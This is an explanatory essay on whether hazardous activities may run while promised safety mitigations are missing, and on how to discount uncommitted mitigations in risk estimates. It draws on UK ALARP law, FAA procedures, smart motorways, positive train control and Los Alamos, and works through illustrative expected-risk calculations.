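If the brigade passes all four tests, the company can claim some credit for it in the slow-fire scenario, though six drills would not justify the tenfold reduction in the earlier table. The claim holds only while the brigade is available, so if the fire chief reports that every engine is at a forest fire, the plant should stop filling the tank until the engines return.

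## May an activity run while a promised mitigation is still missing?

Under British law and the FAA's rules, an existing activity can often continue without a promised safety measure if somebody justifies the risk. Neither sets a fixed date by which the measure must be in place. A chemical plant can stop filling a tank for an afternoon while a measure is missing, but a motorway or a national railway may wait years for one.

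### "Reasonably practicable" and the ability to pay

Section 3(1) of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people who do not work for them, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once a prosecutor has shown that a risk exists, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Albion Chambers' *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010* notes that criminal law rarely places this burden on the defendant. The Court of Appeal accepted it because those who enter a regulated field are best placed to control the harm their work may cause.

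The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, bases its guidance on that judgment. The duty-holder weighs the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE believes that the greater the risk, the more a duty-holder should spend for each unit of benefit, but it has no formula for this. Lord Goff explained in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that likelihood also matters.

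HSE interprets the law to mean that inability to pay is not a defence, though the courts have the final word. HSE lets a railway take into account the cost of a set of barriers, but not the state of its own finances, because HSE wants rich and poor companies to face the same standard.

The railway also cannot simply blame the road authority for not paying. HSE expects duty-holders to consider events outside their control if they can reduce the consequences. Even without barriers, the railway could run its trains more slowly.

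The law can permit an activity to continue without the mitigation, because the cost of a temporary shutdown is part of the sacrifice weighed against the reduction in risk. HSE expects duty-holders to keep that cost down, for instance by fitting a new guard while a machine is already stopped for maintenance. It also accepts that an old plant may lawfully carry more risk than a new one, since retrofitting can be expensive or dangerous and the plant may have few years left. That last reason weakens if the owner extends the plant's life.

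The expected wait for a promised mitigation can decide whether an interim measure is reasonably practicable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway has ordered barriers for a crossing and could meanwhile install a camera that warns train drivers of vehicles on it. The camera costs £30,000 and would prevent three collisions per thousand years. The railway values the harm from one collision at £3 million.

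| Wait for the barriers | Collisions the camera would prevent | Value of the benefit | Cost of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.0015 | £4,500 | £30,000 |
| Five years | 0.015 | £45,000 | £30,000 |

For a six-month wait, the camera costs nearly seven times its benefit, and the railway might persuade a court that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If the wait is five years, the benefit is greater than the cost. An engineer who believes an optimistic delivery date will therefore reject the camera in good faith, and may reject it again each time the barriers are delayed by another six months.

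HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes a continuing duty to review possible measures as circumstances change. A missed delivery date is such a change, so the railway should repeat the calculation with a realistic estimate of the remaining wait, based on how far the date has already moved.

Inspectors can also stop dangerous work immediately. In a case HSE brought against a school trust, tree felling continued the day after an incident until inspectors arrived and served prohibition notices. Stopping tree felling costs little, so the decision was much easier than closing a motorway would be.

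### The FAA rule for existing high-risk hazards

The FAA treats a high risk that is already present differently from one that a change would introduce. Under the sign-off rules for new measures, a proposed taxiway with a high risk stays closed. If staff discover the same risk at a taxiway that has been open for years, the air traffic manual sets out another procedure:

1. The responsible unit sends its evidence to the air traffic safety office, which checks that the risk really is high.
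2. The office's policy director notifies the chief operating officer and the independent oversight service of the hazard and the interim mitigations it needs.
3. The chief operating officer either accepts the interim mitigations and the associated risk, or requires the operation to stop.
4. Thirty days after the notification, the unit must carry out further analysis with the safety office and develop a permanent plan to remove the hazard or reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

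The third step is strict. One senior official has to make the choice, and continuing without any interim mitigation is not among the options.

The fourth step is less clear, because day 30 could be either the deadline for the plan or the day work on it begins. These steps also set no limit on how long the permanent measures may take or how long the interim ones may remain. The unit has 30 days to file its safety document, but that period starts only after it puts the permanent measures in place.

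For emergency modifications, such as an urgent software patch, the time limit starts earlier, when the fix is installed. Staff may install a temporary fix before the usual risk assessment, but they must report it within two days and say when the assessment will happen. The official who authorised the fix must ensure that the assessment takes place within 30 days of installation. The rule sets no deadline for replacing the temporary fix with a permanent one.

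### England's smart motorways

A conventional English motorway has a hard shoulder, a strip at the side where drivers can stop in an emergency. On an "all lane running" smart motorway, the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, and drivers have to reach an emergency area, a kind of lay-by. Drivers who cannot reach one may stop in front of moving traffic. Highways England (now National Highways), the government-owned company that ran these roads, promised several measures to reduce that danger.

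Most of the completion dates below come from National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024).

| Measure | Who had to act | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar to detect stopped vehicles | The road company | Promised in 2016 without a firm date. The 2020 plan said March 2023, later brought forward to September 2022 | On all open all-lane-running roads by September 2022, with performance fixes completed in June 2023 |
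| More than 150 extra emergency areas | The road company, with government money | By 2025, under a promise made in January 2022 | Complete in March 2025 |
| Penalties for driving in closed lanes | The road company for cameras, the police for enforcement | Camera upgrades by September 2022 | Camera upgrades complete in July 2023, but weaker police enforcement than ministers had hoped |

#### Stopped-vehicle detection

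In 2016 the House of Commons Transport Committee urged the government not to proceed with its main investment in smart motorways while major safety concerns remained, according to *Promises over ‘Smart Motorway’ safety were ‘broken’, say MPs*. The government promised improvements and went ahead. According to Highways Magazine's *Senior MP criticises smart motorway safety progress*, the company's chief engineer told MPs that year that the radar worked and would be part of the standard roll-out.

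Highways Magazine found that the radar did not become a standard part of the design until 2018. An MP told the Commons in January 2022 that only 18% of all-lane-running motorway had it by 2019 (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

The 2016 promise referred to future roads but gave no date. In March 2020 ministers announced a plan with 18 measures and £500 million. According to a review for the Office of Rail and Road, the plan's original deadline for installing radar on existing roads was the end of March 2023, so the company finished six months early. The funding and the deadline probably helped, and pressure from MPs and bereaved families may have too.

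Future Transport News reported that the regulator's first assessment found the company had met its installation targets, but the system was not yet performing as expected. A safety case that gave full credit for radar in September 2022 would have done so months too early.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) has the latest official results. In 2025 the company compared the radar's alerts with 24 hours of camera footage from each of 25 schemes. The radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 85%, against a target of 80%. It detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds, or about three quarters of all the stopped vehicles. One stretch of the M1 had missed the detection target three years running, although its 2025 result came from only 29 stops.

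Before the radar arrived, operators relied on cameras, electronic speed limits, lane closures and a system that detects queues from the speed and flow of traffic. A single car stopped on a quiet road at night might not create a queue for that system to detect. The company also aimed for patrols to reach incidents within ten minutes where emergency areas were more than a mile apart. It has met that target every month since September 2022, but this is still a long wait for someone stopped in a traffic lane.

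The IET, a British engineering institution, reported at least 38 deaths on smart motorways between 2014 and 2019, but that count does not show how many radar would have prevented. Collision rates are more informative. For 2018 to 2022, National Highways reports 0.29 injury collisions involving stopped vehicles per hundred million vehicle miles on all-lane-running roads, compared with 0.19 on conventional motorways. At 2022 traffic levels, that difference is about nine extra collisions a year, though other differences between the roads may explain some of it. IAM RoadSmart, a road safety charity, points out that the rate of fatal and serious collisions with stopped vehicles was almost twice as high on all-lane-running roads.

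#### Emergency areas

The first smart motorway pilot, on the M42, had emergency areas every 500 metres. On later roads the typical spacing grew to 2.5 kilometres, about a minute and a half's drive at 60 mph. The MP who gave these distances also said that 40% of breakdowns on all-lane-running motorways happened in a live lane.

In its reply to the Transport Committee's *Rollout and safety of smart motorways* (2022), the government promised £390 million for the extra areas. Main construction began in June 2023 and finished on 31 March 2025, according to National Highways (2025). The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual Assessment of National Highways' performance* explains that the company could take on the work because ministers had cancelled new smart motorways, which freed money and staff. The programme did not cover every gap, and a minister told the Transport Committee's *Smart motorways*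 (2022) hearing that the rest would need money from the next spending period.

During construction, the company had to switch off much of the roads' safety technology. It used other measures to protect drivers and workers, but it could not collect performance data from equipment that was off. Between January and April 2025, up to 14% of the technology was out of use because of the construction. A plan to add a mitigation should therefore cover the risk during the work, when existing protection may be weaker.

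It is too early to say how much the extra areas help. A study of ten earlier areas on the M25 was inconclusive, and the Office of Rail and Road expects no firm conclusions on the whole action plan before 2028. Recorded stops in live lanes have risen since the work ended, but that may only be because the radar now detects more of them.

#### Enforcement of closed lanes

When a vehicle stops in a live lane, operators close the lane by displaying a red X above it. The closure protects people only if drivers obey. In the UK government's *Highways England first year progress report on smart motorways stocktake* (2021), ministers said that the road company upgrades the cameras and the police enforce the law.

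About half of the cameras could detect red X offences a year and a half after the law allowed their use, according to Highways Magazine. The upgrade required changes to police computer systems as well as cameras. Auto Express' *Fines not being enforced for drivers in red ‘X’ motorway lanes* reports that a minister later told MPs that police enforcement had fallen short of the government's initial hopes.

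The enforcement cameras were available 98.1% of the time in 2025, but availability is a poor measure of enforcement because a camera can work all day without anybody receiving a penalty. In October, for example, the company told its supplier to stop sending variable speed data to the police after a fault led to wrongful speeding cases, according to Highways News' *DfT issues scope and purpose update on probe into National Highways*. For its own safety case, the company would need to know how many drivers obey the red X, and in 2025 it was still developing a way to measure that.

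#### Money and electricity

National Highways also set aside £105 million to renew signs, signals, cameras and queue detectors by March 2025. The work ran a year late even though it had funding, an owner and a deadline. By the end of January 2026, National Highways had finished 92% of it and expected to underspend by £18 million. The work was delayed because new signs needed different brackets, components were scarce, and records of existing equipment were incomplete.

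The company cannot control power cuts, and an electricity distributor does not have to warn customers who have no meter. The company has therefore fitted meters at 491 supply points, which entitles it to notice. Planned cuts rose from 29% to 44% of all power cuts on all-lane-running roads in a year. With notice, the company can lower speed limits, close lanes or send more patrols before the signs lose power.

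### Positive train control in the United States

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the crew is about to pass a stop signal, exceed a speed limit or enter a work area without permission. In October 2008, a month after a head-on collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, Congress ordered railroads to install it on many main lines by the end of 2015.

The railroads owned the measure and paid for most of it, but they depended on others for radio spectrum, federal permission for thousands of antennas, and equipment that worked on one another's tracks. As the deadline approached, many warned that they would have to suspend passenger trains and shipments of chemicals such as chlorine, because running them would be illegal. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. The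 Federal Railroad Administration announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 miles that required it, five years after the original deadline.

People died in accidents of the kind the system is designed to prevent. In December 2013 a commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in New York at 82 mph, and four passengers died. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at 106 mph on a 50 mph curve, killing eight. Both accidents happened before the original deadline, so they show the danger of a long installation period, not of the extension.

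Cheaper interim measures existed. After the New York derailment, the federal regulator ordered the railroad to adapt its existing signals to enforce lower speeds at similar places and, until then, to put a second qualified person in the cab there. In Philadelphia, Amtrak already had automatic speed enforcement for trains approaching the curve from the other direction, and it added enforcement for the crash train's direction within days of the crash.

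Accidents also happened during the extension period. In December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, on the first day of passenger service on a new route, killing three people. It had entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph. The NTSB attributed the accident to the track owner's failure to provide an effective mitigation for the curve while positive train control was missing, along with the engineer's inadequate training. Unlike the Philadelphia line, this route had no existing passengers who would have lost service if the opening had been delayed.

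Two months later, an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a parked freight train, killing two crew members. The signals were off because workers were installing positive train control. The NTSB blamed the freight railroad CSX for failing to assess and reduce the risk of running trains without signals.

### The Los Alamos plutonium facility

The main plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened in 1978. The US Department of Energy owns it, a contractor runs it and Congress funds it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reviews its safety and can make recommendations, but cannot order the department to close the building.

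In October 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire could release plutonium. The department's analysis put the possible dose to a member of the public at more than 100 times its guideline of 25 rem. The board asked for immediate steps, such as reducing the plutonium and combustible material at risk, and for longer-term upgrades to fire suppression and ventilation. The upgraded ventilation was meant to keep drawing air through filters after an earthquake so less plutonium would escape.

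The laboratory removed combustible material, moved plutonium into stronger containers and reinforced parts of the building. The larger upgrades took much longer. In 2022 the department's nuclear security agency said it no longer planned to upgrade the ventilation system to the highest safety grade, and would rely on the closed building to hold most of the material in. That upgrade therefore has no completion date. In 2025 the board reported that other safety projects had run late, partly because of inconsistent funding, while the laboratory was expanding its production of plutonium cores for weapons.

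No earthquake has tested the building, so the harm so far is exposure to the risk. Closing the building alone would not have removed that exposure, because the plutonium would still have been inside. The early reductions in combustible material were therefore valuable, because they made a fire less dangerous whether or not anyone was working.

### The case for running meanwhile

Stopping one activity often moves people to another. Drivers who leave a smart motorway may end up on an ordinary main road. For 2018 to 2022, National Highways reports 3.55 deaths and serious injuries per hundred million vehicle miles on its A-roads, compared with 1.38 on all-lane-running motorways and 1.39 on conventional ones. If turning the fourth lane back into a hard shoulder had moved a tenth of the 2022 traffic onto roads with the A-road rate, roughly 20 more people a year would have been killed or seriously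 injured. That is large compared with the nine extra stopped-vehicle collisions, most of which would not have been fatal or serious.

National Highways' *2024 Road safety performance overview* still gives a higher rate for A-roads (3.22) than for motorways (1.29). The Transport Committee, which had criticised the broken promises, agreed in 2021 that the government was right to upgrade the roads instead of restoring the hard shoulder.

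Some measures also can't be finished until the system is running. Engineers can test a radar in a field, but they need to watch real traffic to learn how well it works with four lanes of lorries. Positive train control has to work with actual trains, radio coverage and crews, and railroads found many faults only when they started using it. If such measures had to work perfectly before any service began, engineers would have no way to get them to that point.

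These arguments are much weaker for an activity that has not started. The smart motorways already carried traffic, with hard shoulders, before they were converted, so the company could have delayed the conversion until the radar was ready. In July 2022 the roads minister eventually told MPs that no new scheme would open without stopped-vehicle detection, and the last one, on the M6, opened with it in December 2024.

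There are also many options between normal operation and closure. At DuPont, the track owner could have opened the route with a series of lower speed limits before the curve. The conductor riding with the engineer was still learning the route, so a second person already qualified on it would also have been an improvement. Comparing full service only with no service leaves out these options, which makes full service look better than it should.

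### How interim operation becomes permanent

Critics of interim operation reply that the temporary arrangement tends to stay. The three histories give them some support. Radar took six years to reach all the open all-lane-running motorways after the first promise, positive train control was five years late, and Los Alamos gave up its ventilation upgrade after 13 years. These are well-known cases that people studied because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often it happens. (General statistics on delay bear on how far to discount a promise.)

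An activity can run for years without a promised mitigation partly because each delay is judged separately. At each missed date, the drawbacks of stopping are immediate and visible, while the risk from another six months is small. Managers can reasonably choose the six months every time and end up with five years that none of them would have approved at the start. Years without an accident also make the activity feel safer, even if a long accident-free period was likely anyway. A crossing that averages 20 collisions per thousand years has about a 90% chance of passing any five years without one.

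Owners also have less reason to hurry if the interim arrangement costs them nothing. A warning sign is cheap to leave in place forever, whereas a railroad that has to pay a second person in the cab every day has a reason to finish the signals.

### Interim measures and expiry dates

An interim measure should reduce the same risk as the missing one, and the operator should be able to start it immediately without relying on anyone else. A lower speed limit at a dangerous curve meets both conditions. A publicity campaign about breakdowns is a less convincing substitute for radar, because the driver of a failing car may be unable to choose where it stops.

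The expiry date should apply to the permission to operate, not to the protection. If an order only sets a temporary speed limit to end on 1 June, trains may return to full speed that day with no barriers in place. The order should instead end permission to run the normal service on 1 June and specify what happens next.

The consequence of missing a deadline has to be one that people will enforce. Congress set a deadline that would have stopped much of the American railway, then changed the law as the date approached. A smaller restriction, such as lower speeds on unprotected curves, would have been easier to enforce. The conditions Congress attached to the final two years improved on a bare extension, because a railroad first had to show, among other things, that it had installed its equipment and secured its radio spectrum.

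The restriction should be lifted only once the mitigation meets its performance targets. The smart motorway radar was installed on time but met its detection targets only later. A deadline for installation alone encourages people to install equipment before it works properly and fix it later.

The level crossing shows how these rules fit together. Suppose the present rate is 12 collisions per thousand years, above the railway's limit of 10, so keeping the old timetable is no longer a safe fallback. The road authority has now paid for barriers and expects them to work by 1 March. The railway could issue this order:

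- From today, trains slow down at the crossing, which cuts the predicted rate to 8.
- Permission to run the full timetable ends on 1 June unless tests have shown that the barriers work.
- If they do not work by then, the railway runs half as many trains over the crossing and keeps the speed limit.
- Only the safety director, who is not responsible for the timetable, can grant an extension. The request must state the total wait since the first day and reconsider the £30,000 camera on that basis.

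The figures are invented. The railway would have to check that drivers obey the limit, but it can carry out the whole order without the road authority's help. The three months between 1 March and 1 June allow for ordinary delays. If permission ended on 2 March, the safety director would probably have to extend it almost immediately, and people would take the next date less seriously.

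## How much should an uncommitted mitigation be discounted?

The discount depends on how likely the measure is to be in place and how dangerous the activity is without it. Even moderate doubt removes much of the credit, because the risk without the measure may be ten times the risk with it. A discounted figure is useful for comparing plans but is a poor basis for letting an activity run, because the measure will either be in place or not at the time, and someone can usually check.

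### The expected-risk formula

In a hypothetical example, a ferry company wants to open a route across a busy harbour. The company's engineers put the chance of a serious collision at 1 in 1,000 a year. The port authority has talked about installing a traffic radar, which would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 a year, but it has no budget for one.

If p is the chance that the radar is in place, the expected risk R is:

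R = p × (risk with the measure) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

With p = 0.6, and counting risk in collisions per 10,000 years:

R = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

The radar would remove 9 collisions per 10,000 years, and the company can claim 60% of that, or 5.4. Of the 4.6 that remain, 4 come from the possibility that there is no radar. If the company's limit is 2 per 10,000 years, p, the probability that the radar is in place, has to be at least 8/9, or about 0.89.

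Making the radar ten times as effective would lower the expected risk only from 4.6 to about 4.1, whereas raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower it to 3.7. The company would do better to spend its time getting the port authority to commit.

The same formula applies to doubts about whether a safety claim is correct. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system whose makers are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in a thousand. That 1% doubt could raise the expected failure rate to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate.

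A measure can also end up weaker than planned, which adds a term to the formula. If there is a 60% chance of the full radar, a 20% chance of a cheaper one that cuts the risk only to 5 in 10,000, and a 20% chance of no radar, the expected risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 in 10,000.

### Delay

Suppose the ferry starts at once and the radar is certain to come, but only after three years. Over ten years, the yearly risk is 10 in 10,000 for the first three years and 1 in 10,000 for the other seven. The total is 37 in 10,000, or 3.7 in 1,000. (Adding yearly risks is accurate enough when they are this small.) About four fifths of the total comes from the three years of waiting. A safety case that assumed a working radar from the first day would put the total at 1 in 1,000.

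Each further month of delay adds 0.75 in 10,000, which is three quarters of the risk of a whole year with the radar working.

A risk estimate can account for both delay and non-delivery. If the radar has a 60% chance of arriving after three years and otherwise never comes, the ten-year risk is 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 10, or about 6.2 in 1,000. The author therefore has to state which date p refers to. The port authority might be 95% likely to install a radar eventually but only 10% likely to have it working on opening day, and an author could easily use the 95% for the first year by mistake.

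### Shared causes

Now suppose a second measure is planned, a separate shipping lane marked with buoys, which would also cut the risk to a tenth. With both measures, the risk would be 0.1 in 10,000, and each has p = 0.8. The result depends heavily on whether different bodies decide on the measures or the port authority pays for both from one budget.

| Outcome | Collisions per 10,000 years | Chance if the decisions are independent | Chance if one budget decides both |
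|---|---|---|---|
| Both in place | 0.1 | 64% | 80% |
| Only one in place | 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Neither in place | 10 | 4% | 20% |
| **Expected risk** | | **0.78** | **2.08** |

The shared budget leaves about 2.7 times as much risk, even though each measure is as likely to be implemented as before. This raises the expected risk to just over the limit of 2. No other link between the two decisions gives a higher expected risk for the same values of p, so a single shared decision is the cautious assumption unless the author can show that the decisions are independent.

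A single cause can delay measures that have different owners. In January 2025, an executive order paused some payments under the 2021 US infrastructure act. By April, the US Department of Transportation was reviewing every competitively awarded grant that lacked a signed agreement, according to GAO's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act* (2025). The transport secretary told a Senate committee that the backlog was 3,200 awards, some dating back to 2022, as ENR's *Lawmakers Eye Federal Rail Funding Reform to Support Infrastructure Work* reports. Before the review, two towns waiting for different grants would have seemed independent of each other.

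An author can look for shared causes by listing who must pay for each measure, approve it and build it. Any name that appears more than once may be a shared cause and is worth checking.

### Estimating p from past projects

People who plan a project tend to estimate when it will finish from its own schedule, which rarely allows for unforeseen problems. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster instead chooses a group of comparable past projects, finds out how late they were and assumes that the new one will do no better unless there is strong evidence that it will.

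The UK Department for Transport has used the method since 2004. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 data update that the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared for the department, gives these figures for projects around the world:

| Type of project | Number | Share that finished late | Median overrun | Overrun that one in five exceeded |
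|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 11% | 57% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 0% | 58% |

The median delay is fairly mild, but the delays in the last column are not. If the harbour radar had a three-year schedule and overran like the rail projects, its median delay would be about seven months, with a one in five chance of a delay longer than 22 months. A 22-month delay would raise the ten-year risk from 3.7 to about 5.3 in 1,000.

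The discount can depend heavily on the comparison group. Among 36 British IT projects, eight in ten were late and the median overrun was 51%. Small jobs may also differ from large ones. The consultants examined 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail's database and found that most were maintenance and enhancement work with a median size of £650,000. They recommended separate guidance for rail work of that kind costing less than £7 million. A set of level crossing barriers could well fall into that group.

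The consultants consider 20 to 30 similar projects enough to draw useful conclusions, and they expect the best forecasts to come from combining past results with a detailed estimate of the new project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

These overruns are also too favourable for an uncommitted measure. The consultants measure them from approval of the full business case, which the port authority's radar has not received. The table also omits cancelled projects, because only a project that eventually opened can have an overrun. The figures help to estimate how late a measure will be once its owner has decided to build it, but not how likely the owner is to make that decision.

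#### Safety recommendations

Records of safety recommendations are a better guide to whether an organisation will act at all. The NTSB recommends measures after accidents but cannot make anyone adopt them. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed all 187 of the aviation recommendations it issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025:

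- The NTSB had closed 80 after acceptable action.
- It had closed 29 after unacceptable action.
- It had closed nine for other reasons, such as the recipient having already acted or no longer existing.
- It still had 69 open. In 55 of these cases it was satisfied with the recipient's response, and in 14 it was not.

NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines a satisfactory response to an open recommendation as a plan that would comply once completed. Those 55 were therefore uncompleted plans, and they were between five and ten years old.

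This set of records supports several values of p. The table below applies the ferry formula to those values and to three other rates. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives the board's overall acceptance rate at the time. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports the share of the congressional auditors' recommendations that agencies had carried out after five years.

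| Source of the estimate | p | Expected collisions per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation recommendations with acceptable action by January 2025 (80 of 187) | 0.43 | 6.1 |
| The same, if every promised action eventually happens (135 of 187) | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| The same, counting only those closed as acceptable or unacceptable (80 of 109) | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Auditors' recommendations to the Department of Transportation | 0.70 | 3.7 |
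| Auditors' recommendations across the US government | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| NTSB acceptance rate for 2008 | 0.82 | 2.6 |

None of these rates reaches the 0.89 that the ferry route needs. The first row is the fairest for a company that wants to know whether a measure will exist within five to ten years. An author could leave out the open cases without meaning to mislead anyone, and would get 0.73 from the same records.

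A recommendation isn't a promise, so an owner that has volunteered a measure may do better than these rates. Many of the auditors' recommendations also concern management, not equipment. Results vary widely around the averages. The FAA banned certain open-door passenger flights three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation about harnesses that passengers could not release quickly. The ban needed little besides the FAA's own decision. But by January 2025 the FAA had not satisfied the NTSB's request, repeated five times, for flight data recorders on charter and commuter aircraft. An author should look for past cases in which the owner had similar powers and faced similar costs.

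#### Grants and signatures

An announcement of funding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the money may not yet be legally committed. By 30 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) had announced $1,646 million in grants from its programme for removing or improving railway crossings. It had obligated $708 million, or 43% of that amount, and paid out $38 million. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, which the department generally makes by signing a grant agreement, according to GAO.

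Many of the unsigned grants will presumably be signed later, so that 43% is not an estimate of p. The low payments also understate progress, because the government reimburses costs after recipients incur them. But signing can take years. In GAO's survey of six other transport grant programmes, about 23% of the organisations that won awards in the 2022 round still had no agreement in the winter of 2024–25. Organisations that miss a programme's deadline can lose the money.

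#### Combining the steps

Where no good comparison group exists, an author can estimate the probability of each step towards the measure separately. The level crossing argument had five undeveloped goals, from the road authority's agreement to the final tests. If each goal has a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, p is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses this multiplication for steps that build on one another. Its example is a claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depends on detecting a new kind of attack (48%), then revising the safety case (81%), then removing the system (56%). Multiplying these gives 22%.

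If the author knows how likely each step is on its own, but not how the steps affect one another, subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound on p. With five steps and a 10% doubt about each, p is at least 0.5.

Reviewers should write down their own estimate of p before seeing the author's. Barrett and colleagues suggest this for residual risk as a whole, to reduce bias, and it seems even more useful for p, which depends so much on judgement.

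### No credit

Weighting promised mitigations by their probability gives a company a reason to collect promises, which the simplest rule avoids by giving promises no credit. Suppose the ferry company obtains letters from three public bodies, each of which hopes to provide a measure that would cut the risk to a tenth. The company gives each letter p = 0.5 and treats them as independent. Each letter then multiplies the expected risk by 0.55, and together they reduce it from 10 to about 1.7 in 10,000. The route now meets its limit, although nobody has spent any money and there is a one in eight chance that none of the measures arrives.

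Barrett and colleagues are similarly strict about doubts that an author has identified but not resolved. They say that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case while it has unmitigated defeaters. A missing radar is an obvious defeater for a claim that relies on radar.

Giving no credit also pressures an owner that wants the activity to start. A company that must install its own alarm before opening is likely to find the money. A third party may not feel that pressure. The port authority loses little if the ferry never sails, so the rule mostly penalises the company for the authority's delay. It also gives the company a reason to offer to pay for the radar itself.

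The main drawback of the rule is lost information. Suppose the company could open its route in either of two harbours. In one, a supplier has signed a contract for the radar and begun work, so p is 0.95 and the expected risk is about 1.5 in 10,000. In the other, the port authority has only expressed an interest, so p is 0.2 and the expected risk is 8.2 in 10,000. A board that gives no credit for either radar puts the risk at 10 in 10,000 in both harbours, and learns nothing about where to invest. The rule can also lead to weaker measures. A company that gets credit only for what works on opening day may buy a poor radar now instead of ordering a good one for the spring.

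### Weighted credit

Weighting makes the author state a number that others can challenge. Words such as "likely" leave more room for misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success differently. If one ferry director takes "a good chance" of a radar to mean 60% and another 90%, those readings imply expected risks of 4.6 and 1.9, which are on opposite sides of the limit.

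Numbers can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers were seriously worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Both examples apply to the ferry. The company wants to open its route and knows that 0.89 is enough. An estimate of 0.85 gives 2.35 and an estimate of 0.9 gives 1.9, but past projects can rarely show which estimate is right. Suppose 18 out of 20 comparable radars were working on time, a rate of 0.9. A true rate of only 0.75 would produce a record at least that good about 9% of the time. Twenty projects are enough to reveal a wildly optimistic estimate, but too few to support a decision that depends on the difference between 0.85 and 0.9.

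A deeper objection applies even if p is exactly right. At p = 0.9, the ferry passes with an expected risk of 1.9, but the actual risk to passengers is either 1, if the radar works, or 10, five times the limit, if it doesn't.

Weighting the risk by the chance that the ferry will have a working radar discards useful information, because the company can check for one before the first passenger boards and keep the ferry in port if there is none. A defender of weighting could reply that every risk figure is an average, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 does already combine calm days with foggy ones and alert captains with tired ones. But it averages over those conditions because the company cannot know in advance which voyage will end in a collision.

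Weighting therefore suits decisions people must make before they know the answer, such as which harbour to choose or whether to order the boats. It can also help with irreversible decisions. A company that launches a satellite because another firm has promised to remove it from orbit in ten years cannot wait to see whether the firm keeps its promise. The weighted figure is informative here, but the company should still ask whether it could accept the outcome without the removal service.

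Bloomfield and Rushby would object to weighting an unfinished argument. Their method requires the author to resolve any parts marked as unfinished before assigning probabilities, because the probabilities are meant to measure the doubt that remains in a sound argument. On that view, putting p = 0.6 on an undeveloped goal substitutes a number for the missing argument. An author can avoid the problem by changing the claim to "the expected risk is 4.6 in 10,000, given these records of past projects". The evidence might support that claim, but the expected risk would still not meet the limit.

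### Conditional credit

If the ferry may sail only once the radar works, the safety case does not need an estimate of p. The FAA applies the same logic when it requires approved measures to be in place by the time a change starts. The port authority's chance of getting the radar working affects when the route opens, but it does not affect the risk to passengers unless somebody breaks the condition.

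Even a condition that managers sometimes waive reduces risk a good deal. Suppose the radar has a 60% chance of working by opening day, and that if it isn't working, managers waive the condition one time in four. The ferry then sails with radar 60% of the time, sails without it 10% of the time and stays in port the remaining 30%. The expected risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.6 in 10,000, compared with 4.6 in 10,000 if the ferry sails regardless. If managers always waived the condition, the expected risk would be 4.6 in 10,000 with or without it.

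A reviewer still has to estimate a probability, but it concerns the company's own behaviour, which the company can control. The reviewer can investigate whether the company has waived conditions before, who could waive them, and whether that person would lose money if the ferry stayed in port.

Conditional credit also has drawbacks. The company may have to pay for boats and crews that sit idle while the port authority decides. The rule doesn't help with an activity that is already running and that people depend on, unless the condition includes a restriction that the operator can impose in the meantime. It also fails when nobody can tell whether the measure works until an accident tests it.

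### Reporting the risk with and without the measure

A common-sense compromise is to report both figures, here 10 without the radar and 1 with it, and let the decision-maker judge. This avoids the most serious error of weighting, because the report still shows the worst case. It also shows how much the radar would lower the figure, which a report that gives no credit would omit.

Two figures are not enough, however, as the choice between harbours shows:

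| | Harbour with a signed contract | Harbour with an expression of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the radar (per 10,000 years) | 10 | 10 |
| Risk with the radar (per 10,000 years) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a working radar on opening day | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Expected risk (per 10,000 years) | 1.45 | 8.2 |

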